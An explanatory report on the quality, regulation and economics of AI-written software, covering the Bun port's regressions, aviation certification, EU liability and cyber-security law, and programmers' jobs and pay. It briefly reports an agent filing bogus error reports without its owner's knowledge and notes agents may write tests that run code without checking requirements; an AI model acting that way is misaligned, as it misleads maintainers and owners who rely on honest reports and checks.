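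Some users have had to adapt. A developer's upgrade log, エンジニアノート's *【JS・フロントエンド】Bun 1.3→1.4 移行ログ* (2026), lists four things that broke in working projects. One was a slightly invalid settings file that the old version had accepted. The developer could fix all four without changing the projects' logic. In October, Sumner (2026) announced fixes for another 166 issues in *Bun v1.4.3*. Issues keep turning up in any large program, so the number alone doesn't show that the port went badly.

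The evidence on GitHub's port is mostly about speed. In the company's benchmarks, the new runtime was three to six times as fast as the old one when it ran as a separate program, and six to 21 times as fast when it ran inside another program. Running it inside another program was still optional in October, according to Jovanović. The benchmarks don't measure whether the new code changed anything that customers relied on, but GitHub reduced that risk by shipping 135 releases during the port. Customers received the new code in small pieces, and GitHub could trace a fault to a recent change.

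### Failures traced to AI-written code

A failure is good evidence about AI-written code only if someone has traced it to a change that an AI wrote. People only suspected that AI was involved in the technology outages of November 2026, and Anthropic blamed its leak on a human mistake in the release process, so neither meets this standard.

Sumner published an account of what went wrong in the Bun port. The port introduced 19 known regressions, or breaks in things that had worked before, and the team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently.

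One bug involved an assertion, a line that checks whether something is true. Bun's assertion also added a file to the list Bun uses to update a web page while its developer edits it. In Zig, the line ran every time. The Rust equivalent runs in test versions but not in the version users receive, so the feature worked in testing and failed for some users. A reviewer comparing the two lines would have had to know both languages well to see the problem.

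Another resembles the hard-coded 15 in the flight-delay program. Bun keeps long filenames in blocks of memory, and the Zig code made each block big enough for 2,048 of them. An agent wrote 64 as a temporary value and noted in a comment that a later stage would replace it, but no later stage did. This cut the number of filenames Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. Bun then crashed because of a second mistake, which the agents had copied from the handwritten code.

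Nineteen known regressions is a small number for a program of this size, and Sumner also counted 128 old bugs that the new version fixed. But the regressions got through more than a million automatic checks and at least two AI reviewers for every change. Bun's users are programmers, who can report a crash and install the next version. A firm whose customers can't do that, or would lose money or data in the meantime, has more reason to pay an expert to look for regressions before release.

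## Which software must meet a higher standard, and who enforces it?

How good software has to be depends largely on who is harmed when it fails and whether anyone can reject it before that happens. A patient connected to a faulty infusion pump can't simply report the fault and install the next release, as Bun's users can.

| Software | Who bears most of the loss | What "good enough" requires | Who can refuse it |
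|---|---|---|---|
| Throwaway prototype | Its maker | It works long enough to answer a question | Its maker |
| Internal tool | The firm that built it | Staff notice errors quickly and can work around them | The firm's managers |
| Consumer product | Its customers | It doesn't injure people, destroy their data or let attackers in | Customers, app stores and, increasingly, regulators |
| Shared open-source infrastructure | Everyone whose software depends on it | Changes don't break other programs, and somebody repairs security flaws | Maintainers, and firms choosing what to build on |
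| Medical device or aircraft system | Patients, passengers and crew | Its maker has documented evidence of safety before anyone relies on it | Regulators |

People who make prototypes and internal tools mostly deal with the consequences of their own mistakes, so they have good reason to choose a sensible level of care. For example, if a firm saves money on a program that schedules its staff, its own managers have to fix the shifts it gets wrong.

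Vibe coding suits prototypes best. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2025) draws on 518 accounts of it from 101 blogs, articles and similar sources. People liked the speed, but most thought the resulting code was flawed. Many skipped testing or asked the AI that wrote the code to check it. That does little harm in a prototype, but some of them went on to build products they couldn't debug. The accounts can't show how common this is, since they come only from people who chose to write about their experience.

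A program can also move into a riskier category without any change to its code. In *Neue Produkthaftung*, Januschewsky (2026) describes building work tools with Claude Code. One of them, RockerMail, was due to go to outside testers in mid-December 2026, the first of his apps that other people would use. Until then, a fault could hurt only him. He argues that new European liability rules matter more than the EU's AI Act to small firms that build their own software. A firm that tolerated rough code in a prototype needs to reconsider that decision when it gets its first customers.

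AI companies draw similar distinctions. Rohan Varma, who leads the team behind OpenAI's coding tool Codex, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the tool can test code and look for security problems. But Mims (2026) reports in *The AI Superstars Who Say a ‘Vibe Slop’ Crisis Is Coming* that human engineers are still responsible for reviewing AI-written code in critical infrastructure that serves millions of people.

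### How an aircraft standard works

Aviation authorities in the United States and Europe accept the DO-178C standard as a way to show that aircraft software is safe. Engineers assign each piece of software a level from A to E based on the worst that could happen if it failed. At Level A, a failure could cause a crash, and the software must meet 71 objectives. At Level D, a failure could cause only minor problems, such as slightly more work for the crew, and the software must meet 26. Level E software has no effect on safety and no objectives to meet, so some programs on an aircraft need only satisfy their buyer.

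For the other levels, the developers write down what the software must do, then link each requirement to the code that carries it out and the tests that check it. They must base the tests on the requirements, not the code, and then measure how much of the code the tests run. If the tests never reach some of the code, the developers may have missed a test or a requirement, or the code may be unnecessary and have to be removed.

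The amount of testing depends on the level. Suppose a warning must sound when an aircraft is low and its landing gear is up. At level C, the tests must run every statement, so one test with the aircraft low and the gear up is enough. At level B, they must also make each decision come out both ways, which takes a second test in which the warning stays silent. At level A, they must show that each condition can change the result by itself. That takes three tests:

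- low, gear up: the warning sounds
- low, gear down: silence
- high, gear up: silence

If the programmer typed "or" instead of "and", the faulty program could still pass level B testing. An engineer could satisfy level B with one test at low altitude with the gear up and another at high altitude with the gear down, and the program would pass both. Level A also requires a test at low altitude with the gear safely down, which would expose the mistake because the warning would sound when it shouldn't. Level A testing remains practical for complicated decisions, since ten conditions have 1,024 possible combinations but can require as few as 11 tests.

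At the higher levels, someone other than the author must check much of the work. The authority can inspect the records and refuse to certify the aircraft, while buyers of ordinary software can rarely inspect such records. IEC 62304, a standard for medical software, also requires more evidence where a failure could cause a more serious injury.

DO-178C does not require a person to write the code. An agent can draft requirements, code and tests, and do the tedious work of keeping the links between them up to date. If people verify everything the agent produces, as they would a colleague's work, the firm doesn't have to prove that the agent is reliable. It does need that proof if it wants the agent to replace one of the required checks. Proving it would be difficult for a language model, because the model may give different answers to the same question and its maker may withdraw it after a year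 or two.

Some of the habits that experts dislike in agents also create more work under this standard. Doernenburg's agent proposed an unnecessary cache, and in aircraft software somebody would have to justify, test and review that cache or delete it. An agent could also write tests that exercise all of its code without checking whether the code meets the requirements. AI can probably make aircraft software cheaper, but the saving will be smaller than for a prototype because so much of the work is proving that the code is right.

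### Who pays when software causes harm?

Most software reaches its users without any such inspection. Sellers usually license software "as is", without promising that it works, and often limit compensation to what the customer paid. Courts do not always enforce these terms, but the terms help firms leave users with the losses when software fails.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, will soon stop software makers from using contracts to exclude or limit their liability to people injured by defective software. It defines software as a product, whether it runs on a customer's device or is an online service. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless.

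The directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. If a photo app erased a family's pictures, its maker might have to pay to recover them, but probably not if the family had a free backup. The directive does not cover purely financial losses, so if the flight-delay program sent an alert late and a passenger had to buy a new ticket, the passenger would need to rely on another law.

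Only individuals, not companies, can claim under the directive, and it does not cover property used exclusively for professional purposes. An airline that lost money because of the same program would still have to rely on its contract. The usual disclaimers therefore keep much of their force when one business sells software to another.

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. It isn't defective merely because a better one exists. This is a good-enough standard, but it covers only safety, so tangled code doesn't breach it if the product is safe.

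Internal quality could still matter once somebody makes a claim. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the firm to disclose relevant evidence in an understandable form. If the firm fails to do so, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the firm proves otherwise. The court must make a similar presumption if the claimant shows that a defect is likely but would find it excessively difficult to prove, for instance because the technology is complex. A firm with clear code, test results and review records would be better able to respond than one whose agents wrote code that nobody had read.

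Makers of most goods can escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale. The directive denies software makers this defence if the defect was caused by a bad update, or by the lack of a necessary safety update, while they could still update the product. Injured people generally have up to ten years after the product goes on sale to bring a claim, so a firm that releases a cheap app and then stops maintaining it could face claims years later.

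In the invented failure example, the directive would make the firm bear some of the users' loss of 800, though how much depends on the kind of damage.

*EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), an update by the law firm Reed Smith, notes that after a correction, the new rules cover products that go on sale after 8 December 2026, not after 9 December as the directive originally stated. Earlier products stay under the old rules. Each country must pass its own law to put the directive into effect. Less than four months before the deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, and twelve others had prepared drafts. Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky. In countries that miss the deadline, injured people may at first be unable to use the new rules against a company.

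The EU's Product Liability Directive applies to software whether a person or an AI wrote it. European politicians have not settled whether AI also needs its own liability rules. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October that members of the European Parliament were split over reviving a separate law.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

Compensation comes only after the damage, but the EU's Cyber Resilience Act is meant to keep insecure products off the market. It applies directly in every member state, and most of its duties begin on 11 December 2027. Stanislavova (2026) explains in *EU Cyber Resilience Act* that products must then have secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities when they go on sale. Their makers must fix later flaws without delay and provide free security updates, usually for at least five years.

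National authorities will be able to withdraw products that break the rules and fine firms up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But makers of most products will assess their own compliance, and only higher-risk products, such as firewalls and smart cards, will need an independent check. An authority may therefore not discover a problem in an ordinary app until customers are already using it, whereas an aviation authority examines the evidence before an aircraft enters service.

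Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* sets out the deadlines: an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a full notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a vulnerability, or within a month for an incident. A firm will struggle to meet these deadlines if nobody there understands its code, although an AI agent might help to trace the fault.

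Products on sale before 11 December 2027 are generally exempt from the other duties unless their makers substantially modify them later, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*. The duty to report still applies to them, even after the maker has stopped supporting them. Prototypes are treated more leniently, because unfinished code that a firm shares for testing or review doesn't count as being on the market, according to *Securing the Intangibles*, a summary of the rules by the chipmaker Microchip.

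The two European laws also reinforce each other. Under the European Union's liability directive, a court presumes a product is defective if it breaks mandatory safety rules intended to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. A firm that ignores a security requirement could therefore face a fine from a regulator and find it harder to defend itself if an injured customer sues.

### Does AI make weak code more dangerous?

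AI-written code often contained security flaws in early tests. Pearce and colleagues, cited by Fawzy and colleagues, found vulnerabilities in about 40 percent of 1,689 programs written with GitHub's Copilot assistant. Veracode, a company that sells security testing, gave more than 100 models 80 coding tasks that could be solved safely or unsafely. Its *2025 GenAI Code Security Report* says the models' code contained a known type of flaw in 45 percent of the tests. Newer and larger models wrote more working code but were hardly any safer.

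Both studies chose tasks in which a security mistake was easy to make, so these figures do not mean that almost half of AI-written software is insecure. Neither study gave the same tasks to human programmers for comparison, and all the models are now out of date. The results do show that working code could still be unsafe, so a firm that checked only whether its program worked would have missed many of the flaws.

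AI also changes how likely someone is to find a flaw. Suppose a criminal could make $1,000 by breaking into a small firm's booking system. If an expert needs a week and $5,000 to find a way in, the firm is fairly safe however careless its code. If an agent can find one for $50, the firm becomes a worthwhile target even though its code hasn't changed. Much mediocre software may have escaped attack only because nobody thought it worth the effort.

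In early December 2026, the US National Security Agency warned that recent, still undisclosed discoveries by AI companies could pose "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, though it did not see an immediate and widespread one. Eight large technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, joined the agency in urging organisations to adopt encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, Stanislavova reports. The warning concerned encryption, which specialists design and examine for years. If AI can find weaknesses there, hurriedly written business software is unlikely to stay safe through obscurity.

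The same tools help defenders. A firm can search its own program for flaws before releasing it, and unlike most attackers it has the source code. An agent can also draft a repair in minutes, so a flaw that once went unfixed for months because nobody had time may now take little work to fix.

Repairing a flaw still often takes longer than finding it. Someone has to confirm that the flaw is real, write a repair, check that the repair doesn't break anything else, and release it. Attackers can exploit the flaw until customers install the new version. AI speeds up the writing and some of the checking, but it can't make a hospital restart its equipment or find an owner for an abandoned app. If AI finds flaws faster than people can get through these steps, the number of known but unrepaired flaws will grow. AI is therefore more likely to improve security for firms that maintain their software and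 can update it automatically, while software that nobody maintains will probably become more dangerous.

As AI gets better at finding flaws, the legal standard also rises without a change to the law. The Cyber Resilience Act prohibits the sale of products with known exploitable vulnerabilities, and AI will make more vulnerabilities known. The Act also requires "state of the art" protection for data, which changes as technology does. Under the liability directive, a maker can usually avoid paying by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That will be hard to prove if an inexpensive agent could have found the defect. Finland doesn't allow this defence, according to Reed Smith.

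### Why some open-source projects refuse AI code

Companies build open-source software, which anyone may use and change, into products they sell, often without paying its maintainers. European law largely protects those maintainers. The liability directive excludes open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. If a company includes such software in a product and a defect in the software hurts someone, the company can be liable, but the volunteer who wrote the software is not.

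The Cyber Resilience Act similarly covers open-source software only when someone supplies it commercially, and it exempts people who contribute code to projects they aren't responsible for. Stewards, the Act's term for organisations that give sustained support to software intended for commercial use, must have a security policy and report serious problems, but the European Commission says they can't be fined. A company that sells a product therefore has to make sure its open-source components are safe, but it may rely on unpaid maintainers to keep bad changes out.

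AI has made that work harder. An agent can write a change in a few minutes that takes a maintainer an hour to review, and the contributor may not have read it. If about half of the changes that pass the tests still deserve rejection, as in METR's study, a maintainer can manage two changes a week, but not fifty. GitHub has introduced new policies and features to deal with the volume, according to Mims.

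In May 2026, Mario Zechner, who created the software that runs inside the popular AI agent OpenClaw, banned a programmer from one of his projects. The programmer's agent had repeatedly filed bogus error reports without its owner's knowledge. Zechner uses AI for drudge work on his own projects, but he and his collaborator Armin Ronacher object to people who let it replace the work of designing and testing a system. They warn that this "vibe slop" will lead to buggy software, outages and security flaws. Their warning is based on experience rather than measurements.

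Other projects have banned AI contributions outright. Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system, did so in April 2024, citing copyright, quality and ethical concerns. QEMU, a program that lets one kind of computer imitate another, followed in 2025. Its contributors must certify that they have the right to submit their code, and its maintainers did not think anyone could confidently do that for AI output while the copyright status of that output was unsettled.

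Such bans keep out good work, and they are hard to enforce because a maintainer often can't tell whether an AI wrote a careful change. But they let a maintainer reject obvious AI output without spending an hour explaining what is wrong with it. Better models may weaken the complaint about quality, but they won't resolve the copyright question, and they could add to maintainers' workload by making plausible-looking changes even easier to submit.

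## Why might cheap code raise or lower the value of skilled programmers?

Open-source maintainers now receive more proposed changes than they have time to review, which makes good reviewers more useful. Programmers as a group may still end up worse off. Cheap code affects both how many programmers firms employ and how much they pay for each kind of skill. The number of jobs can fall while pay rises for the programmers who remain, or it can grow while pay falls.

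### How many programmers would firms need?

Suppose a piece of software takes ten weeks of programmer time and AI cuts that by 60 percent, to four weeks. If firms sell the same amount of software as before, they need 60 percent fewer programmers. To keep everyone employed, they must sell 2.5 times as much, because 2.5 × 4 weeks is ten weeks.

Customers might buy that much more if the price falls far enough. The price elasticity of demand measures how strongly they respond. With an elasticity of 1.3, a price cut of 1 percent raises sales by about 1.3 percent. If the price of software halves, the elasticity that keeps employment steady is

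log 2.5 ÷ log 2 ≈ 1.3

| Elasticity of demand | Sales after the price halves | Programmers employed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.7 times as much | 30% fewer |
| 1.3 | 2.5 times as much | about the same |
| 2.0 | 4 times as much | 60% more |

In this example, the price falls by less than the labour because it also has to cover servers, sales staff and the AI itself. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. If firms kept most of the saving as profit and cut the price by only a quarter, the elasticity would have to be about 3.2.

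The hope that cheaper production creates jobs is often called the Jevons paradox, after the nineteenth-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. Bessen (2019), in *Automation and Jobs*, found the same pattern in two centuries of data on American textiles, steel and cars. Automation at first increased employment in these industries because people wanted much more of the product once it was cheap. Later they had about as much as they wanted, and further automation cut jobs. TPRI (2026), the Boston University research group that Bessen directs, credits past improvements in software productivity with lower prices, new products and more developers.

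Software may not stay in that first phase. Fortune (2026) argued that cheaper production adds jobs only if it reaches unmet demand. It noted that accounting software eliminated many bookkeeping jobs even as the accounting industry grew. Schmidt (2026), in *Everyone Gets Jevons Paradox Wrong*, expects more software and fewer developers. He thinks companies are short of good ideas, not of people to carry them out, and that one freelancer with AI now does the work of several. He also expects restaurant owners, coaches and teachers who never employed a developer to build much of the new software themselves.

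Many firms have long lists of features they would like, so the shortage of ideas probably varies by company. Schmidt's point about restaurant owners is a more serious problem for the calculation above, because the 2.5 figure must include only software that somebody pays programmers to make. If the world's software output rises tenfold but teachers and shopkeepers produce most of it, programmers' employment could still fall.

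### Which skills would be worth more?

AI complements a skill if it makes the skill more valuable, and substitutes for it if it makes the skill less needed. It can do both to different skills of the same programmer. An agent that adds a page of late arrivals to the flight-delay program substitutes for the ability to write such pages. But it complements the ability to notice that the page should have used the named threshold instead of repeating the number 15, because agents produce many more pages to check.

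*Expertise* (2025), by the MIT researchers David Autor and Neil Thompson, presents a theory of how automation affects pay. It starts from two clerical jobs that computers transformed. Between 1980 and 2018, the number of bookkeeping and accounting clerks in the United States fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their typical pay rose from about $13 to $18 an hour after inflation. Over the same period, the number of stock and inventory clerks rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, while their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

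Computers took over different kinds of routine work from accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Accounting clerks stopped doing the easy parts of their job, filing and basic arithmetic, but still had to find out why accounts did not balance. The tracking and price calculations that computers took over from inventory clerks had required training, and the remaining work was counting and stocking shelves, which most people can do.

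Autor and Thompson assume that a worker must be able to do every task remaining in a job. When automation removes the hardest task, more people qualify and competition among them lowers pay. When it removes the easy tasks, the remaining work is mostly difficult, so fewer people qualify and those who do can earn more. The theory therefore predicts that pay and employment will move in opposite directions.

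Autor and Thompson tested this on 303 occupations, using the rarity of the words in a task's description to measure how much expertise the task needed. A substantial rise in an occupation's required expertise (one standard deviation) went with an 18 percent rise in wages, and employment tended to fall. Separately, occupations that gained tasks also gained workers. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may also have declined because each clerk became so productive that employers ran out of work for them, as in Bessen's second phase.

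The same task can be easy in one job and require expertise in another. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) uses basic programming as an example. Senior engineers find standard code and routine debugging easy, so AI that does this work leaves them more time for design and difficult problems, and their pay should rise. For junior engineers, writing code that works is the expert part of the job. Autor and Thompson expect AI to lower entry-level pay but perhaps increase entry-level employment, as the field opens to people who know what they want to build but lack deep technical skill. These may be much the same people as Schmidt's restaurant owners, who would build software without becoming programmers.

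The prediction for senior engineers depends on AI continuing to take only the easy parts of the job. Early tools did little more than complete a line of code, but agents now do jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they are improving at work that calls for judgment. If they take over most design decisions, senior programmers will be in the position of the inventory clerks. Autor and Thompson accept that automation can remove the skilled parts of an occupation at one time and the easier parts at another. Amazon's computer systems first took much of the thinking out of warehouse work, and its robots may now take over the lifting, leaving fewer jobs that are more technical and better paid.

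AI coding agents make some craft skills less valuable and others more valuable. Keeping functions short and simple used to take a practised programmer, but agents now do it when an automatic checker reports the complexity of their code, so a firm no longer has much reason to pay a person extra for that skill. The firm still needs someone who can recognise that three numbers in different files are the same threshold, and this ability is more useful now because AI produces more files.

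### How much of the extra code reaches users?

If human judgment is the scarce part of software production, unfinished work should pile up waiting for it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked for this in the records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They compared three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the programmer types; agents that work under the programmer's supervision; and agents that work unsupervised and produce a finished pull request. They took each Copilot user's start date from Microsoft's internal records. For other tools, they used public traces, such as the instruction file that Claude Code reads.

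Programmers often try a new tool when they are about to be busy, so comparing their output before and after would exaggerate the tool's effect. Demirer and colleagues therefore matched each adopter with a developer who never adopted the tool and had been similarly active in the same week one year earlier. They went back a year because many people who seemed not to use AI in 2025 were probably using it privately. They followed both developers from 11 weeks before the adoption date to 30 weeks after, and compared each one's output with that person's own earlier average.

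The two groups followed the same trend before adoption and diverged afterwards. As a check, Demirer and colleagues repeated the analysis with two products that were not AI tools. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on the number of commits. Docker, a tool for packaging software, raised commits by 23 percent, far less than the agents did.

Autocomplete raised commits by about 40 percent. Adding supervised agents brought the increase to about 140 percent, and adding independent agents brought it to 180 percent. But the effect shrank at almost every step towards a finished product:

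| Stage of production | Output with AI, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Some of the 17-fold increase in lines is wordiness, which doesn't benefit customers. But wordiness can't explain the gap between commits and releases, because a wordy release still counts as one release. The figures also average each developer's percentage increase, and the least active developers had the largest increases. Supervised agents raised commits by 217 percent for the least active quarter of developers and 62 percent for the most active quarter, so total work grew by less than the table suggests.

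The study has other limits. It covers only public projects, and developers chose when to adopt AI. The last of them did so in December 2025, before the current models came out. The 30 percent figure for releases also excludes independent agents, which couldn't publish releases.

Demirer and colleagues then checked whether people used the new software. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month to about 100,000 in April 2026, and the number of new Chrome extensions more than doubled from its 2023 level. But total use of new apps in the three months after release did not rise in any of the four marketplaces the researchers studied. The share of new iPhone apps that got fewer than ten ratings in their first three months grew from 79 to 86 percent.

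This is discouraging for anyone who hopes demand for software will rise 2.5 times. But the study covers only apps that the public downloads, not software that firms buy from one another or build for their own staff. New apps may also need more than three months to find an audience.

### Why the scarce part earns a larger share

A bicycle factory with 200 wheels can build at most 100 bicycles, no matter how many frames it has. Even if frames become free, the factory can't use extra ones without more wheels, so it will pay a lot for another pair of wheels. The elasticity of substitution measures how well one input can make up for a shortage of another. It is zero for frames and wheels. When it is above one, either input can largely stand in for the other.

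Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 0.25 between the work arriving from one stage of software production and the human effort at the next. They used only the autocomplete results, because autocomplete helps with nothing but writing code, so any later gain must have passed through stages where people did the work. At each stage,

growth in output = [0.75 × *A*⁻³ + 0.25]^(−1/3)

Here *A* is the growth in work arriving from the previous stage. The weights 0.75 and 0.25 are the initial importance of that work and of human effort, respectively. The exponent −3 is (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25, where 0.25 is the elasticity.

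If the amount of code doubles and people do no more checking than before, output at the next stage rises by 43 percent. If firms paid for each input according to what a little more of it would add to output, the share going to human effort would rise from 25 to 73 percent. If code could substitute more easily for human effort, with an elasticity of 2, the same doubling would raise output by 72 percent and the human share would fall to 19 percent.

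The shares move this way because, when the elasticity is below one, extra code is of little use without someone to check it. The price firms will pay for code therefore falls faster than its quantity grows, so they spend a smaller share of their budget on code and a larger share on checking. With these settings, unlimited free code would raise releases by only about 9 percent if people did no more of the later work. Autocomplete produced almost exactly the same increase by roughly tripling the number of lines.

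Demirer and colleagues call their model highly stylised. It uses the same elasticity at every stage, but agents did better than it predicts at several middle stages, probably because they help there too. It also holds human effort fixed, whereas programmers who spend less time writing code can spend more time reviewing it. Reviewers will therefore earn much more only if few other programmers can do the job well. Demirer has urged managers to make this shift, and according to Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, he suggests smaller teams with more people merging, releasing and maintaining software.

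In the model, AI makes written code abundant, while people supply review, coordination and design decisions. The argument therefore doesn't imply that writing elegant code is the scarce human contribution. Survey evidence is consistent with this. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. Of those asked, 71 percent agreed that they had moved towards reviewing higher-level matters such as design and intent, while 14 percent disagreed. More than half now spent extra effort checking that a change addressed the right problem.

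Their complaints were mostly about things other than style. Since AI arrived, 60 percent of the developers had more often met changes that were too large to review comfortably, and 49 percent had more often met authors who couldn't explain their own changes. Subtly incorrect code had also become more common. But about as many developers saw a decrease in code that broke the firm's conventions as saw an increase. The one traditional craft problem that may have grown was code that duplicated something already in the program. A reviewer can catch that without being able to write elegant code, but must know the program well.

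### Will AI take over review as well?

One reply is that review is only the latest bottleneck, and AI will soon remove it too. Some companies already act as though it has. Newman and colleagues report that the software firm StrongDM tells its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans".

At the surveyed company, AI review had not solved the problem by August 2026. Of the developers who answered, 82 percent had used AI to review code, and large majorities said it made their reviews better and faster. Yet those who used it had no less trouble keeping up with the volume of changes, and by one measure slightly more. This suggests that faster reviewing was not enough to offset the extra code. It doesn't prove that AI review is useless, because the people with the most to review have the most reason to try it.

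The company that He and colleagues followed got further by changing its review rules. As AI review spread, the company let more changes through without a person reading them. People still reviewed more changes in total than before, and the queue for careful human review never regained its earlier speed, but a smaller share of changes had to go through it. A firm can therefore make reviewers less scarce by requiring human review for a smaller share of changes. That risk may be sensible for an internal tool but reckless for a medical device.

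AI can also make review less valuable well before it replaces reviewers. If agents produce three times as many changes but each needs only a third as much checking, firms need the same number of hours of review as before. Review becomes more valuable only while the volume of code grows faster than the checking per change shrinks. Since 2025 volume has grown faster, and 56 percent of the developers in Newman and colleagues' survey found it harder to keep up than before AI, while 22 percent found it easier. More reliable models could reverse this trend by reducing the checking each change needs.

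Such an advantage may be temporary, as it was in chess. Teams of a person and a computer briefly beat both the best people and the best computers, until computers improved so much that the human partner added nothing. Autor and Thompson think it is hard to predict which partnerships between people and AI will last. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that money will go to whoever can verify AI's work and accept liability for it, but calls the present arrangement, in which a person checks the output, "dynamically unstable".

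Accepting liability may be the most durable part of a skilled programmer's work. An AI reviewer can find a fault, but it can't compensate an injured customer, so a firm that sells software will want some assurance before it relies on an AI reviewer. The firm could get that assurance without a programmer reading the code, for example if an insurer accepted test results and a record of few failures instead.

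If AI does take over review, the bottleneck will move to whatever people still have to do, such as deciding which software is worth making. The app figures suggest this may already be happening. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether new apps go unused because they are poor or because users have no attention to spare. Better programmers could help if the apps are poor. If users' attention is the limit, firms would do better to pay people who know what customers want and how to reach them, many of whom have never written a program.

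## What has happened to programmers' jobs and pay?

Software developers in the United States still earn far more than most workers, and unemployment among technology workers is below the national rate. But companies are hiring less than half as many software engineers as in 2022, and the number of developers in their early twenties has fallen sharply. Economists disagree about how much of these declines is due to AI.

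The US had 1.72 million software developers in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*. Their median pay was $135,980 that May, compared with $50,980 for all workers. The Bureau expects the number of developers to grow by 10 percent between 2025 and 2035, compared with 3 percent for all occupations. Its earlier forecast for developers, covering 2023 to 2033, was much higher, at 17.9 percent.

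It also expects about 106,100 openings a year for developers and testers together, but only about 18,500 of these come from growth. The rest depend on employers replacing people who retire or change occupation, and a firm may not replace them if AI can do the work.

More recent figures cover different groups of workers. CompTIA, which certifies technology workers, publishes monthly figures for all technology occupations, from support staff to developers. CIO Dive reported the figures for April 2026. Rachitsky (2026) used two private datasets in *State of the tech job market*. One tracks job openings at more than 9,000 technology companies worldwide, and the other tracks the job changes of 124 million professionals.

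| Measure | Latest figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment in US technology occupations, April 2026 | 3.5%, against 4.3% for all workers | CIO Dive |
| New US postings for technology jobs, April 2026 | 271,483, part of a three-year high | CIO Dive |
| Openings for engineers at technology companies worldwide, November 2026 | up 2.5% in a year, after rises of 29% in 2024 and 15% in 2025 | Rachitsky |
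| Software engineers hired in the US, May 2025 to April 2026 | about 113,000, down from a peak of 239,000 in 2022 | Rachitsky |

CompTIA's figures look healthier than Rachitsky's partly because they cover every industry. Only about a tenth of American developers work for software publishers, and many others work for banks, insurers and manufacturers. In October, CompTIA (2026) reported that employers' demand for technology workers had reached a three-year high. In December, CompTIA's *Technology workforce grows outside the tech sector* (2026) found that hiring activity was well above the previous year's level. Other industries may be hiring some of the developers that technology companies no longer want.

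The monthly numbers are noisy, however. In April, employment in technology occupations reportedly rose by 260,000, which is more than the Bureau expects the number of developers to grow in ten years.

Hiring can also fall without an equal fall in jobs. Suppose a firm has 100 engineers, and in a normal year 20 leave and it hires 22. Then the job market cools and only eight leave. If the firm hires nine, its hiring has fallen by more than half, but it still has more engineers than before. Something like this could happen without AI, and people looking for a first job would lose out.

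Rachitsky reports that openings for engineers have risen 44 percent since January 2024 while hiring has fallen 17 percent, and concludes that great engineers are getting harder to hire. These figures don't firmly support that conclusion, or the hope that employers prize craftsmanship, because the openings are worldwide while the hires are American, and a company can leave an advertisement up without hurrying to fill the post.

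### Young workers in the payroll records

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) is the best-known study of what has happened to younger workers. It groups occupations by AI exposure, which is an estimate of how much of the work a language model could do or speed up. It then uses records from ADP, the largest payroll provider in the United States, to track employment in each group by age from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

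In August 2026 they extended the data to June. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement*, summarise the results. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the more exposed occupations had fallen about 11 percent, while in the less exposed ones it had grown about 10 percent. The gap comes from dividing one by the other:

0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81

Employment in the exposed jobs was 19 percent lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with other jobs, compared with 15 percent a year earlier. Nearly half of that gap came from growth in other jobs rather than losses in the exposed ones. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and there was no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

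Employers mostly reduced their hiring of young people and did not dismiss more of them. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to AI. Base pay barely changed, although the records leave out bonuses and company shares, which can be a large part of a developer's income. Autor and Thompson had expected nearly the opposite for junior engineers, with lower pay but perhaps more jobs.

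Developers fit the general pattern. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which updates the study every month, the number of developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen substantially, the number in the next age groups has fallen modestly, and the number of older developers has grown. Customer service representatives show a similar pattern. At launch, the dashboard covered 25,000 firms, all with at least five years of ADP records, so it misses start-ups, which might be hiring young programmers.

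Critics quickly proposed other causes. Fortune reports that Google economists pointed to interest rates, and others to overhiring by technology companies during the pandemic. High interest rates make it more expensive to expand, and firms that had hired too many people in 2021 and 2022 did not need new graduates in 2023.

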